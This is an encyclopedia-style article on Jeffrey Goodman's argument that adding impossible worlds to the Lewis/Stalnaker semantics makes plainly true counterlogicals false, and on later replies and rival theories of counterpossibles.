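# Jeffrey Goodman's new problem of counterpossibles

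## Counterfactuals with impossible antecedents before 2004

A counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case", where A is the antecedent and C the consequent. Philosophers use counterfactuals to analyse causation, knowledge and rational choice, so a theory of when they are true matters beyond the study of language. Most counterfactuals have antecedents that could have been true, such as "if the match had been struck, it would have lit". A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose antecedent could not have been true, such as "if seven were even, it would be divisible by two". A counterlogical is a counterpossible whose antecedent is impossible on logical grounds alone, such as "if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining".

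The standard theory of counterfactuals makes every counterpossible true. Many philosophers think this is a mistake (the old problem of counterpossibles) and correct it by adding impossible worlds to the theory. In 2004 Jeffrey Goodman argued that this correction makes some plainly true counterlogicals false, which he called the new problem of counterpossibles.

### Truth at the closest worlds

David Lewis opened *Counterfactuals* (1973, reissued in 2013) with the usual example of an ordinary counterfactual, "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over." Lewis took it to be about possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On his account, the sentence is true if tailless kangaroos topple over in any possible world that resembles ours "as much as kangaroos having no tails permits it to". In some other possible worlds, tailless kangaroos stay upright because gravity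 is weaker or each animal has a third leg. Lewis's account excludes those worlds because they differ from ours more than the loss of the tails requires.

Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, had reached much the same view by asking how a person decides whether to accept a conditional. Developing a suggestion of Frank Ramsey's, he answered that the person hypothetically adds the antecedent to their beliefs, makes any other changes needed to keep those beliefs consistent, and then considers whether the consequent is true. To turn this account of belief into an account of truth, he replaced the adjusted beliefs with a possible world.

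Philosophers write the counterfactual as A □→ C. On the Lewis/Stalnaker semantics, it is true at a world w when C is true at all the possible worlds closest to w where A is true. Let f(A, w) be the set of those closest worlds, and [C] the set of possible worlds where C is true. Then:

A □→ C is true at w if and only if f(A, w) ⊆ [C]

Stalnaker assumed that there is always exactly one closest world, and Lewis allowed ties. Lewis also wanted to cover cases where worlds get closer and closer without end. For example, someone under seven feet tall could have been over seven feet by an inch, half an inch, a quarter of an inch, and so on. So on his official definition, A □→ C is true if either there is no possible world where A is true, or some possible world where A and C are both true is closer than any where A is true and C is false.

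Closeness here means similarity in the respects that matter, and which respects matter depends on the conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates this with Willard Quine's example of whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults if he had been in charge in the Korean War. The bomb sounds right when people are discussing his brutality, and catapults sound right when they are discussing his choice of weapons. Counterfactuals are vague, and Lewis thought it was no flaw to analyze them using an equally vague relation of similarity.

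### Why everything follows from an impossible antecedent

If A is impossible, no possible world makes A true, so f(A, w) is empty. The truth condition requires C to be true at every world in f(A, w), which holds automatically because the empty set contains no world where C is false. Kocurek's survey of the debate, *Counterpossibles*, compares this to the claim that all the zebras in an office are wearing pants, which is true if the office has no zebras. The same reasoning applies whatever C is, so the conditional is also true with "not C" in place of C. Philosophers call this vacuous truth, and vacuism is the view that every counterpossible is vacuously true.

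Stalnaker's theory also makes every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent true. His selection function must always return a world, so he added an "absurd world", in which contradictions and all their consequences are true. The function returns this world when the antecedent is impossible, and since every sentence is true there, so is the consequent.

The absurd world is based on explosion, the principle of classical logic that a contradiction entails every sentence. Suppose it is raining and not raining. Then it is raining, so it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. But it is also not raining, so the moon is made of cheese. Explosion gives the vacuist a real argument, at least about counterlogicals. If C follows logically from A, it is natural to think that C would be true if A were. Since everything follows from a contradiction, every counterfactual with a contradictory antecedent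 would then be true.

Lewis's own defence was more casual. In a passage that Kocurek quotes, he wrote that when the antecedent is not something one can seriously entertain, one may react "with a shrug: If that were so, anything you like would be true!" This is a weak argument, since it reports a reaction that only some people have. Lewis also saw that a theorist who prefers to call all counterpossibles false can define a second conditional that is true only when A is possible and A □→ C holds. The choice between calling them all true and calling them all false makes little substantive difference, and critics object that in both cases the consequent has no effect on the truth value.

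The best-known objection comes from Daniel Nolan's *Impossible Worlds* (1997). The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, that is, to construct with ruler and compass a square equal in area to a given circle. Mathematicians later proved that nobody can. It seems true that if Hobbes had done it, sick children in the South American mountains would not have cared, but false that every proposition would have been true. Later writers usually pair the sentence about the children with its opposite, that they would have cared, which seems just as false. The original problem of counterpossibles is that all three counterfactuals are true on the Lewis/Stalnaker semantics.

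Nolan's case rests mainly on how people argue about rival theories, since a few odd sentences about Hobbes would be little reason to revise a successful theory. For example, the axiom of foundation in set theory rules out, among other things, sets that are members of themselves. Someone who accepts the axiom will normally think it necessarily true, but will still agree that if it were false there would be a non-well-founded set, and deny that 1 would then equal 2. Philosophers who think Plato's theory of Forms or Leibniz's metaphysics could not possibly be right routinely have firm views about what would be the case if it were. If vacuism is correct, every such view is true and so is its opposite, which leaves it unclear what critics are doing when they reject a theory for its consequences.

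Nolan is careful not to rest too much on this. He declines to appeal to proofs by reductio, in which a mathematician assumes something impossible and derives a contradiction. A reductio with "so the moon is made of green cheese" in the middle is a bad proof, but perhaps only because that step is not obviously valid. Vacuists can similarly say that the sentence about Hobbes is true and merely sounds false, a reply that Timothy Williamson later worked out in detail.

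### Adding impossible worlds

The repair, called the extended semantics, is to drop the word "possible" from the truth condition. A □→ C is then true when C is true at all the closest worlds where A is true, whether or not those worlds are possible. The formula is unchanged, but f(A, w) and [C] may now contain impossible worlds. Nolan credits Stephen Read and Richard Routley with earlier versions of this proposal.

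On this account, some impossible worlds are just like ours except that Hobbes secretly squared the circle. At another impossible world, which Nolan calls the "explosion" world, every proposition is true. The explosion world is about as unlike ours as a world could be, so worlds of the first kind are closer. In those worlds, the children take no interest in geometry, and most propositions that are false in our world are still false. Stalnaker's theory already included one impossible world, but this account needs more than one.

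On the broadest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009), an impossible world is a way things could not have been. Narrower definitions require some law of logic to fail in such a world. The difference matters for cases like "if water were hydrogen peroxide", where the antecedent is impossible, on the usual view, but breaks no law of logic.

Lewis rejected impossible worlds because he believed that other possible worlds are as real as ours. On his view, a world with blue swans contains real blue swans, so an impossible world could contain something that both is and is not a swan, and a contradiction would be true in reality. Few philosophers share his view of worlds. Most take a possible world to be something abstract that represents how things might be, and the simplest model is a set of sentences. The set containing "this is a swan" and "this is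 not a swan" represents an impossibility, but it is an ordinary set and can exist without any contradiction being true. Nolan points out that anyone who builds possible worlds out of sentences probably believes in the inconsistent sets already, and Kocurek reports that few metaphysicians now worry about impossible worlds as entities.

Nolan's working principle is that for every proposition that cannot be true, there is an impossible world where it is true. He bases this on the way people talk. When given an impossible description, however wild, they will say it is a way things cannot be.

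The principle's breadth is also why Nolan does not close worlds under any logic, meaning that he does not require whatever follows from the truths at a world to be true there too. Some logicians had wanted impossible situations to obey a logic just weak enough to block explosion. But most weak logics keep the rule "A and B, therefore A", and one can ask what would be the case if that rule failed too, for example if conjunctions behaved like simple sentences with no parts. One can even ask what would be the case if the correct logic were S, a system in which "A, therefore A" is invalid. A logic that held at every world anyone could reason about would have hardly any rules. Nolan therefore keeps classical logic. In his formal model, an argument is valid when it preserves truth at all possible worlds. He places no constraints on impossible worlds, so a sentence can be true, false, both or neither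 there, whatever the values of its parts.

Nolan's principle does not provide all of this freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it concerns single impossible sentences, while many rules of logic relate several sentences to one another. Getting worlds where A is true and B is true but "A and B" is not requires a stronger principle, which in effect allows any combination of true and untrue sentences and is much less intuitive. Nolan's model has such worlds because he puts no restrictions on it.

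The extended semantics supports fewer inferences. On the Lewis/Stalnaker semantics, if A entails C then A □→ C is true, because every possible A-world is a C-world. This is no longer guaranteed once impossible worlds are included. Nolan welcomes this, and gives the example of a distant electron that both has and lacks negative charge. By explosion, the existence of such an electron entails that all Australians vote for the Greens. He thinks it false that they would do so if there were such an electron, since nobody would know about it.

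But harmless inferences lose their guarantee too. If proving π rational would make someone rich, then presumably it would also leave them with more than five dollars, but no rule of logic now guarantees this. Nolan answers that the closest impossible worlds are mostly well behaved, with "the odd isolated glitch", and that the facts of finance will be in order at a world whose glitch is in geometry. Inferences that logic used to guarantee therefore depend on which impossible worlds are closest. Nearly the only general law he expects to survive is A □→ A, and even that depends on how one sets up the details. Goodman objected that appealing to closeness is not enough for some plainly true counterlogicals.

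### Strangeness of Impossibility

Adding impossible worlds to the ordering might also change the truth values of counterfactuals that the original semantics got right. "If I had no legs, I could not walk" is true. But the ordering now includes impossible worlds where the speaker has no legs and walks anyway, perhaps because he also has legs. If one of these were among the closest worlds where he has no legs, the sentence would be false. To prevent this, Nolan proposes a condition called Strangeness of Impossibility, which says that every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible world is. When A is possible, the closest A-worlds are then all possible, and the extended semantics agrees with the Lewis/Stalnaker semantics. It follows that A □→ B is true whenever A is possible and B is necessary.

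David Vander Laan challenges that consequence with a counterexample, which Kocurek retells. A graduate student writes a program that searches for a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The claim at issue is that if this program were to print "Contradiction!", Peano arithmetic would be consistent. The antecedent is possible, because the computer could malfunction, and the consequent is presumably a necessary truth. Strangeness of Impossibility therefore implies that the claim is true, but it sounds false. People who hear it as false seem to assume that the program works and suppose instead that arithmetic is inconsistent. They are then considering an impossible world, even though the antecedent is true in some possible worlds.

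A defender can reply that a hardware fault departs far less from actuality than a failure of arithmetic does, and that the claim sounds false only because the printout would be evidence of inconsistency. Nolan raises the same doubt about one of his own examples, in which all the experts come to accept intuitionistic logic. He suggests that the conditional may be evidential and not a counterfactual of the right kind. The defender's reply has some force, but it requires explaining away what looks like an ordinary use of "if it were".

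Kocurek lists Edwin Mares, Barak Krakauer, Mark Jago and Boris Kment as accepting the condition, and Nolan, Vander Laan, Sara Bernstein and Justin Clarke-Doane as rejecting it. But in 1997 Nolan was "tempted" to impose the condition. He offered it as a conjecture about how people judge similarity, and suspected that it sometimes fails.

The dispute hardly matters for counterlogicals. Strangeness of Impossibility ranks every possible world closer than any impossible one, but it does not rank the impossible worlds against each other. Since no possible world makes a contradiction true, whether "if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" is true depends entirely on how the impossible worlds are ranked.

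## Goodman's argument that true counterlogicals come out false

Jeffrey Goodman, a philosopher at James Madison University in Virginia, published "An Extended Lewis/Stalnaker Semantics and the New Problem of Counterpossibles" in *Philosophical Papers* in 2004. He is not the better-known Nelson Goodman, whose 1947 paper *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals* dealt with the older question of which facts a speaker may hold fixed while supposing something false.

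The extended semantics was meant to stop false counterpossibles from counting as true. Jeffrey Goodman argues that it implies that some plainly true counterpossibles, namely certain counterlogicals, are false.

On the extended semantics, A □→ C is false only if C fails to be true at one of the closest worlds where A is true. The argument therefore depends on two premises, that some counterlogical is plainly true and that its consequent fails to be true at one of the closest worlds where its antecedent is true. Critics can deny either premise. Goodman took up the objection he thought most plausible and argued that it is not compelling.

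The second premise depends on how one ranks impossible worlds. Schoonen (2016), in *Thinking the Impossible*, quotes Goodman's description of the ranking, on which worlds with "small violations" of our logic are closer to the actual world than worlds with "large violations".

A vacuist could welcome the argument, but Goodman does not seem to have been one. Kocurek lists his paper among the non-vacuist works. The argument is compatible with non-vacuism, since someone can hold that some counterpossibles are false and still think that the extended semantics counts the wrong ones as false.

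### A model with two impossible worlds

A small model, which is not Goodman's own example, illustrates how the problem can arise. Suppose that it is not raining, and consider "if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining". Kocurek takes this sentence from Francesco Berto and colleagues, who pair it with "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining". Two counterfactuals with the same antecedent and contradictory consequents normally sound incompatible, but these two sound fine together, apparently because each consequent just repeats part of the antecedent.

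This example uses only three worlds, each of which is a set of sentences. World 1 consists of the actual truths and the contradiction, and World 2 consists of those sentences plus "it is raining".

| Sentence | Actual world | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | not true | not true | true |
| It is not raining | true | true | true |
| It is raining and not raining | not true | true | true |
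| Changes from the actual world | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At World 1, "it is raining and not raining" is true but "it is raining" is not. No possible world is like this, but Popieluch (2018), in *Context-indexed Counterfactuals and Non-vacuous Counterpossibles*, gives a formal version of the extended semantics that allows such a world, because at impossible worlds the model assigns a truth value directly to every sentence, including complex ones.

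Popieluch's truth condition for counterfactuals closely follows Lewis's official one. A □→ C is true at w if there is some world k where A is true, and C is true at every A-world at least as close to w as k is. Suppose we measure closeness by counting changes. If k is World 1, the condition fails because "it is raining" is not true there. If k is World 2, it still fails, because World 1 is closer and so must also be checked. The model has no other candidate for k, so "if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" is false.

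The companion sentence, "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining", is true, since it is not raining at either world. So the model gives different verdicts on two sentences that seem equally good, only because the actual weather is dry. On a wet day, the same method would reverse the verdicts. It is hard to believe that the weather affects which half of a contradiction one may infer from it.

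### How much depends on counting changes

Counting changes is a crude way to measure similarity, and nobody in this debate defends it as a complete measure. But the same result follows from the weaker assumption that a world never gets closer to ours by keeping all its departures and adding one more. World 2 has the one change found at World 1 plus another, so World 1 is at least as close. Even a tie makes the conditional false, because the consequent has to be true at all the closest worlds.

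Nor is there anything special about rain. Let T be the set of actual truths and A any impossible sentence. If every set of sentences is a world, then T ∪ {A} is one. Every other world where A is true has that same change and at least one more, so T ∪ {A} is the closest. It follows that:

A □→ C is true if and only if C is A itself or C is already true

On this measure, supposing something impossible has no consequences. "If seven were even, it would be divisible by two" comes out false because seven is not in fact divisible by two. The sentence about Hobbes and the sick children gets the right verdict, but only because the children did not care about geometry. Examples like this, whose consequent is an ordinary truth unrelated to the antecedent, are therefore poor tests of the extended semantics.

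Possible worlds do not have this problem, because logic forces further changes. If it is raining and windy at a possible world, then it is raining there, and no ranking can produce an exception. Once any set of sentences counts as a world, the ranking alone has to rule out such exceptions. Counting changes also makes a world with the usual consequences of a supposition look very distant, while World 1 has only one change. For example, if "A, therefore A or B" holds at a world where it is raining, then "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese" is true there, and so are endlessly many sentences like it.

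Schoonen discusses two sentences that the minimal-change measure also gets wrong. Intuitionistic logic does not accept the law of excluded middle, which says that for every sentence, either it or its negation holds. So it seems true that if intuitionistic logic were the one true logic, excluded middle would fail, and false that it would be valid. If classical logic is correct, the measure reverses these verdicts, because the validity of excluded middle is already one of the actual truths.

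According to Schoonen, Goodman considered a related group of three sentences with the same antecedent and concluded that one should prefer the sentence whose consequent least violates the actual facts. Schoonen finds this strange, and it does look wrong as a general rule. It would favour "excluded middle would be valid", even though anyone who knows intuitionistic logic can see that the opposite follows from the antecedent. In this case, the choice should depend on the content of the antecedent rather than on closeness to the facts.

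### Closing worlds under classical logic

An obvious way to exclude World 1 is to require that whatever follows logically from the truths at a world is also true there. This makes the rain sentence true. Ferreira (2018), in *The Problem of Counterpossibles*, proves a more general result for semantics whose worlds all obey classical logic. If B₁, …, Bₙ together entail C, and each of them would be true if A were, then C would be true if A were. This follows because all the Bs are true at every closest A-world, and C is true wherever all the Bs are.

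To apply this to the rain sentence, let A be "it is raining and not raining" and let A also be the only premise. If A were true, A would be true, and A entails "it is raining". So if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining, as Goodman's first premise requires.

World 2 also fails the requirement, because it contains a contradiction and so, by explosion, would have to contain every other sentence. The only world left where the contradiction is true is Stalnaker's absurd world, so every counterfactual with a contradictory antecedent is true again.

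Another option, which Ferreira recommends, is to remove the absurd world and keep only logically consistent worlds, including ones that are impossible in other ways, such as a world where water is hydrogen peroxide. Contradictions are then true at no world, so counterfactuals with contradictory antecedents are vacuously true. Ferreira accepts vacuism about counterlogicals to get a stronger logic for counterfactuals, and thinks it much less objectionable than vacuism about all counterpossibles. This avoids Goodman's problem, but only by agreeing with Lewis about the sentences Goodman discussed.

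Schoonen's objection to Goodman's distinction between small and large violations of logic also relies on explosion. If any contradiction makes everything true, no violation could be small. But this is a problem only if worlds have to contain everything that their truths classically entail. World 1 and World 2 don't have to, and each contains a contradiction while nearly everything else stays the same. The distinction therefore makes sense on the theory that Goodman was attacking.

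Schoonen then recovers the distinction with an ordering from Mark Jago, which counts the steps of inference from a world's truths to an obvious impossibility. The rain sentence is still false on this ordering, because World 1 and World 2 both contain an obvious impossibility from the start and therefore tie, and a tie is enough to make the sentence false.

A logic without explosion might rule out World 1 without bringing back the absurd world. Philosophers later debated whether any such logic is suitable. Nolan's reason for not closing worlds under a weak logic also still applies, since people can suppose that its rules fail too.

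### Is the counterlogical true?

The case for Goodman's first premise is that someone who supposes that it is raining and not raining has already supposed that it is raining. Kocurek notes that even non-vacuists tend to think A □→ A is trivially true, and "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" differs from an instance of it only by leaving out half of the consequent.

Leaving out half does take an inference, though, and the supposition already breaks a law of logic. A critic can ask why the rule "A and B, therefore A" should still hold. Kocurek mentions the temptation to think that if the impossible had happened, anything could have happened. If so, then if it were raining and not raining, it might not be raining, and it would be wrong to say that it would be. (This assumes that "it might not be" contradicts "it would be" in counterfactuals, which is a common view but a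 disputed one.)

Jonathan Lowe's theory of counterfactuals, which Kocurek also describes, gives a definite reason to reject the premise. With □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly", Lowe takes A □→ C to be equivalent to:

□(A → C) and (◇A or □C)

The arrow is the material conditional, which is false only when A is true and C is false. If A is a contradiction, □(A → C) holds automatically and ◇A is false, so the counterfactual is true only if C is necessary. Rain is not necessary, so the rain sentence is false. But the theory also implies that "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining and not raining" is false. Most people will find that harder to accept than any of Goodman's assumptions.

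The critic has a better reply, which appeals to context. In a discussion of what would happen if conjunctions did not entail their conjuncts, someone might reasonably hesitate over the rain sentence, so the sentence is not plainly true in every conversation. But one ordinary conversation in which it is true, and in which the extended semantics makes it false, would be enough for Goodman's counterexample.

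Rejecting the premise is also awkward for non-vacuists in particular. They gave up a simple and successful theory because it conflicted with people's judgments about Hobbes and the sick children. The judgment that it would be raining if it were raining and not raining seems at least as firm, and a non-vacuist who dismisses it needs to explain why the judgments about Hobbes deserve more trust.

### Is the offending world among the closest?

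The second premise is easier to resist. The extended semantics, as Nolan presents it, leaves the ranking of worlds largely to context. It implies that the rain sentence is false only when combined with a measure of closeness on which World 1 is among the closest worlds. A defender can say that counting changes is the wrong measure, since it doesn't treat a failure of logic as making a world more distant.

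The defender can even use Goodman's own phrase, "violations" of logic. A contradiction is true at both worlds, but at World 1 a conjunction is also true without one of its conjuncts. At World 2 conjunction works normally, as far as the three sentences go. World 1 therefore departs further from the rules of logic, though less far from the facts about the weather. If the rules matter more, World 2 is closer and the rain sentence is true.

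It is hard to say how much more the rules of inference matter than the facts. Suppose that obeying the rules always outweighs matching the facts. Every sentence is true at the absurd world, so whatever follows from the truths there is also true there. That world therefore breaks no rule of inference and is the closest, which makes all the counterlogicals with contradictory antecedents true again. If the facts always outweigh the rules, World 1 is closest and Goodman is right. The defender needs a ranking in between, on which it is worth adding a false sentence about the weather to keep "A and B, therefore A", but not worth adding every false sentence to keep explosion.

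Such a ranking is somewhat plausible, since people who reason about contradictions do seem to keep the first rule and drop the second. But so far the ranking has only been chosen to fit the verdicts the defender wants, which does not explain why they are correct. Schoonen points out in the defender's favour that nobody has a complete account of similarity for possible worlds either. Still, whenever a conjunction is true at a possible world, its conjuncts are true there too, however the worlds are ranked. With impossible worlds, the defender has to rely on the ranking even for that.

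Another option is to leave World 1 out of the model. Ferreira argues that a theory can use some impossible worlds without using all of them, provided that the problem at hand gives a good reason for the restriction. Wanting conjunctions to entail their conjuncts might be such a reason. But he also observes that every restriction leaves some sentences true at no world, which makes counterfactuals that begin with those sentences vacuously true. If the model has no worlds where a conjunction is true without its conjuncts being true, then every counterfactual that begins by supposing there is such a conjunction is true, including "If a conjunction were true without its conjuncts being true, the moon would be made of cheese."

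## Replies and rival theories from 2004 to 2026

Few philosophers besides Schoonen have discussed Goodman's argument by name. Later writers on counterpossibles mostly cite him in passing or not at all, and they built their theories to solve other problems. But each theory has consequences for "if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" (the rain sentence), so it can be assessed as a possible reply to his argument.

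### Similarity without counting

Vander Laan (2004), in *Counterpossibles and Similarity*, discusses nearly the same example as Goodman, whose paper appeared the same year, but does not mention him. He thinks it is true that if France were a monarchy and France were not a monarchy, France would be a monarchy.

This sentence led him to correct his truth condition. He had first counted A □→ C as true if some world where A and C are true is closer than every world where A and "not C" are true. But at the closest world where France both is and is not a monarchy, C and "not C" are both true, so that world would have to be closer than itself. He therefore replaced "worlds where 'not C' is true" with "worlds where C is not true".

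The correction helps only if the closest worlds exclude those like World 1, where the conjunction is true but "it is raining" is not. Vander Laan accepts that such worlds exist, but calls this kind of failure a "gratuitous departure from actuality". He admits that a contradictory antecedent may bring logical chaos to mind, but replies that the France sentence is too plausible for such worlds to be closest in every context. Like the defender in the previous section, he infers which worlds are closest from the verdict he wants.

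He has a better argument against counting changes. He considers the objection that the closest world where A is true is always the one that adds only A to the actual truths. Two obvious ways to measure differences would give this result, and he shows that neither works even for possible worlds.

One way to measure the distance between two worlds is to count the propositions on which they differ. Suppose two possible worlds differ on P. For every proposition Q on which they agree, they differ on "Q if and only if P". They therefore differ on at least as many propositions as they agree on. Since there are infinitely many propositions, any two possible worlds differ on as many propositions as there are in total, so all possible worlds are equally far apart by this measure.

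The other way counts world V as closer than world W if W differs from the actual world everywhere V does, and elsewhere too. Suppose V and W are possible worlds that meet this condition. Let P and Q be false at the actual world, with P true at both V and W, and Q true only at W. Then the material conditional "if P then Q" is true at the actual world and at W, but false at V. So V differs from the actual world on something where W does not, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore, no two possible worlds can be compared in this way.

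Vander Laan concludes that similarity in Lewis's theory does not depend on how many propositions worlds differ on, and that nobody has to measure impossible worlds that way either. This shows that Goodman's problem does not follow from Lewis's notion of similarity alone, but it does not refute the assumption that a world with all of another world's departures from actuality, plus one more, is never the closer of the two. No two possible worlds are related in this way, so someone who applies the assumption only to impossible worlds does not contradict Lewis's ranking of the possible ones.

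Vander Laan also considers the doubt that the rain sentence may not be true because, if it were raining and not raining, it might not be raining. He accepts that France might not be a monarchy in his own example, but still holds that it would be one. Lewis defined "if A, it might be that C" as the denial of "if A, it would be that not C". Vander Laan rejects this definition because it assumes that C and "not C" are never both true at the closest worlds, which is false when the antecedent is contradictory.

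### Background facts and a priori connections

In *Remarks on counterpossibles*, Brogaard and Salerno (2013) give explicit conditions for ranking impossible worlds. Their worlds are maximal sets of sentences, which means that for every sentence, a world contains the sentence, its negation or both. Possible worlds also contain everything that follows from their members, but impossible worlds need not.

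They argue that similarity to the facts is not enough, with an example like the intuitionistic one that Schoonen discusses. Paraconsistent logics reject explosion, but if explosion is actually valid, a world where paraconsistent logic is correct and explosion is still valid preserves more actual truths than one where explosion fails. Brogaard and Salerno therefore give weight to a priori connections, which a speaker can know without evidence from experience. On their account, an impossible world w₁ is closer than an impossible world w₂ if and only if:

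1. w₁ does not contain more sentences formally inconsistent with the relevant background facts than w₂ does; and
2. if they contain the same number of such sentences, w₁ preserves more a priori implications between sentences than w₂ does.

Context determines the background facts and which implications count as a priori for the speaker. Brogaard and Salerno treat no logical truth as a priori by default, because otherwise "paraconsistent logic is correct" would imply a priori that explosion is valid.

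They do not cite Goodman, but one can apply their conditions to his problem. Suppose the dry weather is a background fact. World 1 contains only one sentence inconsistent with it, the contradiction, while World 2 also contains "it is raining". World 1 is therefore closer, and the rain sentence is false. If the speakers do not hold the weather fixed, the worlds tie on the first condition. The second condition then favours World 2 only if the contradiction implies "it is raining" a priori for these speakers, which requires the context to make an exception to the default.

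In *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?*, Baras (2019) proves that the first condition is stricter than it looks. If the antecedent is added to the set of actual truths, it is the only member that can conflict with the background facts, so no world with any further conflict is among the closest.

Baras does not discuss Goodman either, but this result yields a simple case of the new problem. "It is not raining and it is raining" is a different sentence from "it is raining and not raining". The first is a contradiction, so it is inconsistent with any facts, and none of the closest worlds contains it. The counterfactual "if it were raining and not raining, it would be not raining and raining" is therefore false in every context.

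Baras's own objection concerns the second condition. He argues that adding actual truths to a world neither conflicts with the background facts nor removes any implications the world preserves. So one of the closest worlds where water is not H₂O also contains "water is H₂O", which means that if water had not been H₂O, it might have been H₂O.

He considers a repair that breaks ties in favor of the world with fewer clashes. A clash is a sentence that is formally inconsistent with an a priori implication of another sentence in the same world. But he shows that, since every sentence implies itself, a world has either no clashes or infinitely many, so the repair can only separate perfectly coherent worlds from all the others.

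The repair makes matters worse for the rain sentence. A contradiction is inconsistent with every other sentence, so every world where it is raining and not raining has infinitely many clashes, and the new condition does not distinguish between these worlds. The rain sentence is then true only if the background facts imply that it is raining. The repaired theory therefore wrongly predicts that, on a dry day, the sentence is false in every context. This is a definite prediction, contrary to Baras's complaint that the theory makes no substantial predictions because one can choose the background facts and the implications to fit the verdict one wants.

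### Worlds that obey other logics

In 2014, Bjerring, in *On Counterpossibles*, argued that the trouble lies in the worlds themselves. He cites Goodman only as one of several philosophers who take impossible worlds to be maximal sets. His argument starts from a theorem that every maximal set that is inconsistent in classical propositional logic has at least one of these defects:

- It contains a sentence and its negation.
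- It contains a conjunction and the negation of one of its conjuncts.
- It contains two sentences and the negation of their conjunction.

In a maximal set with none of these defects, "and" and "not" behave exactly as they do in classical logic, so some assignment of truth values makes all its members true.

The conditional "if intuitionistic logic were correct and A ∧ B were true, A and B would be true" is true because intuitionistic logic keeps the usual rules for "and". If a single closest world makes it true, that world has one of the defects, for example that some C and its negation are both true there. Then it is also true that if intuitionistic logic were correct and A ∧ B were true, C and "not C" would both be true, even though intuitionistic logic does not allow contradictions.

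Ties between closest worlds do not solve the problem. If two closest worlds contain different contradictions, no particular contradiction is true at both. But C and "not C" are both true at one of them, so the claim that C and "not C" would never both be true comes out false, which is also the wrong result.

The argument assumes that the closest worlds where intuitionistic logic is correct are classically inconsistent. One could instead use a consistent world that merely contains the sentence "intuitionistic logic is correct". Bjerring replies that someone who asks what would happen if a law of nature were false wants to know about a world that breaks the law, not one that obeys it but contains a sentence denying it. The analogy is reasonable, but a critic who rejects it can also reject the argument.

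Bjerring's counterexamples do not include the rain sentence, because anyone who supposes a contradiction expects the closest worlds to contain one. World 1 has the second defect and World 2 has the first, and maximality does not determine which world is closer.

Dropping maximality avoids the argument, but Bjerring is not satisfied with letting every set of sentences be a world. He thinks that if intuitionistic logic and A ∧ B are true at a world, the way worlds are constructed should guarantee that A and B are true there. This is close to Goodman's complaint. Bjerring's solution is to sort worlds by logic. Each world contains everything that follows from its members in some logic, and different worlds may obey different logics. When an antecedent presupposes that a certain logic is correct, the worlds that obey that logic are the closest. It follows that:

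If C follows from A in logic L, and A presupposes that L is correct, then A □→ C is true

This makes it true that if a paraconsistent logic with the usual rules for "and" were correct, and it were raining and not raining, it would be raining. But "if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" does not mention a logic, so the context has to supply one.

Nolan objected to the simpler approach of making all impossible worlds obey one weak logic that lacks explosion and keeps "A and B, therefore A". He argued that people can suppose any logic to be incorrect, and Brogaard and Salerno turn this into a counterexample. Whatever logic L one chooses, the sentence "If L were not the correct logic, all and only the theorems of L would be valid" should be false. But if every world obeys L, no world makes the antecedent true and the consequent false, so the sentence cannot be false.

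Using many logics avoids this example but not a more general one from Rasmussen (2016), in *Counterpossibles and the nature of impossible worlds*. For any list of permitted logics, it should be false that if every inference valid in any of them were invalid, some inference valid in all of them would be valid. But no world that obeys a logic on the list makes the antecedent true. Bjerring had anticipated this kind of objection and allowed a logic with hardly any rules, whose worlds can be almost any sets of sentences. This readmits World 1, and again only the ranking can stop it from affecting the truth value of the rain sentence.

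Rasmussen concludes that sorting worlds by logic achieves nothing, because one can let every set of sentences be a world and say that worlds obeying the logic named in the antecedent are closer than those that don't. He adds that Bjerring confuses containing the sentence "intuitionistic logic is correct" with obeying intuitionistic logic. A world where A ∧ B is true but A is not true violates intuitionistic logic even if it contains that sentence.

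This criticism of Bjerring is fair, but it does not help with the rain sentence, because Rasmussen's closeness condition applies only when the antecedent names a logic. Rasmussen cites Goodman only in passing and states the extended semantics in the form that Vander Laan had corrected. In that form, the rain sentence is false even if World 2 is the only closest world.

Weiss (2017), in *Semantics for Counterpossibles*, objects instead to the ordering of worlds by closeness, which Lewis pictured as a system of spheres around the actual world. Weiss argues that adding impossible worlds to the spheres validates inferences that are intuitively invalid. A single ordering connects counterfactuals with different antecedents. For example, if A □→ B and B □→ A are both true, then the closest worlds where A is true are also the closest worlds where B is true, so whatever would be true if A were true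 would also be true if B were.

Weiss turns to *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") logics, which can select the relevant worlds separately for each antecedent. Some of them have similar problems, but Weiss finds at least one fairly weak system that seems adequate for both counterpossibles and ordinary counterfactuals. Without a common ordering, World 1 no longer has to be selected just because it has few changes, although a weak logic does not guarantee that it is left out.

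### Vacuism and a fallible heuristic

If all counterpossibles are true, the rain sentence is true and there is no need to rank impossible worlds. Timothy Williamson defends this view with an argument that uses only possible worlds. He assumes that the truth of a counterfactual depends only on which possible worlds make its antecedent true and which make its consequent true, and that A □→ C is always equivalent to A □→ (A ∧ C). If A is impossible, A ∧ C is true at no possible world, whatever C is, so every counterfactual with antecedent A has the same truth value as A □→ A, which is true. Non-vacuists reject the first assumption because they distinguish between sentences that are true at exactly the same possible worlds.

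According to Williamson, some counterpossibles seem false because people rely on a heuristic. When they accept a counterfactual, they reject any other with the same antecedent and an incompatible consequent. The heuristic works well when the antecedent is possible, but people also apply it when the antecedent is impossible. For example, they accept "If Hobbes had squared the circle, the sick children would not have cared" and so wrongly reject "If Hobbes had squared the circle, the sick children would have cared."

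Berto, French, Priest and Ripley (2018), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, defend non-vacuism against this explanation and against Williamson's other arguments. They also argue that his account of how people know what is possible, which relies on counterfactual reasoning, leads towards non-vacuism.

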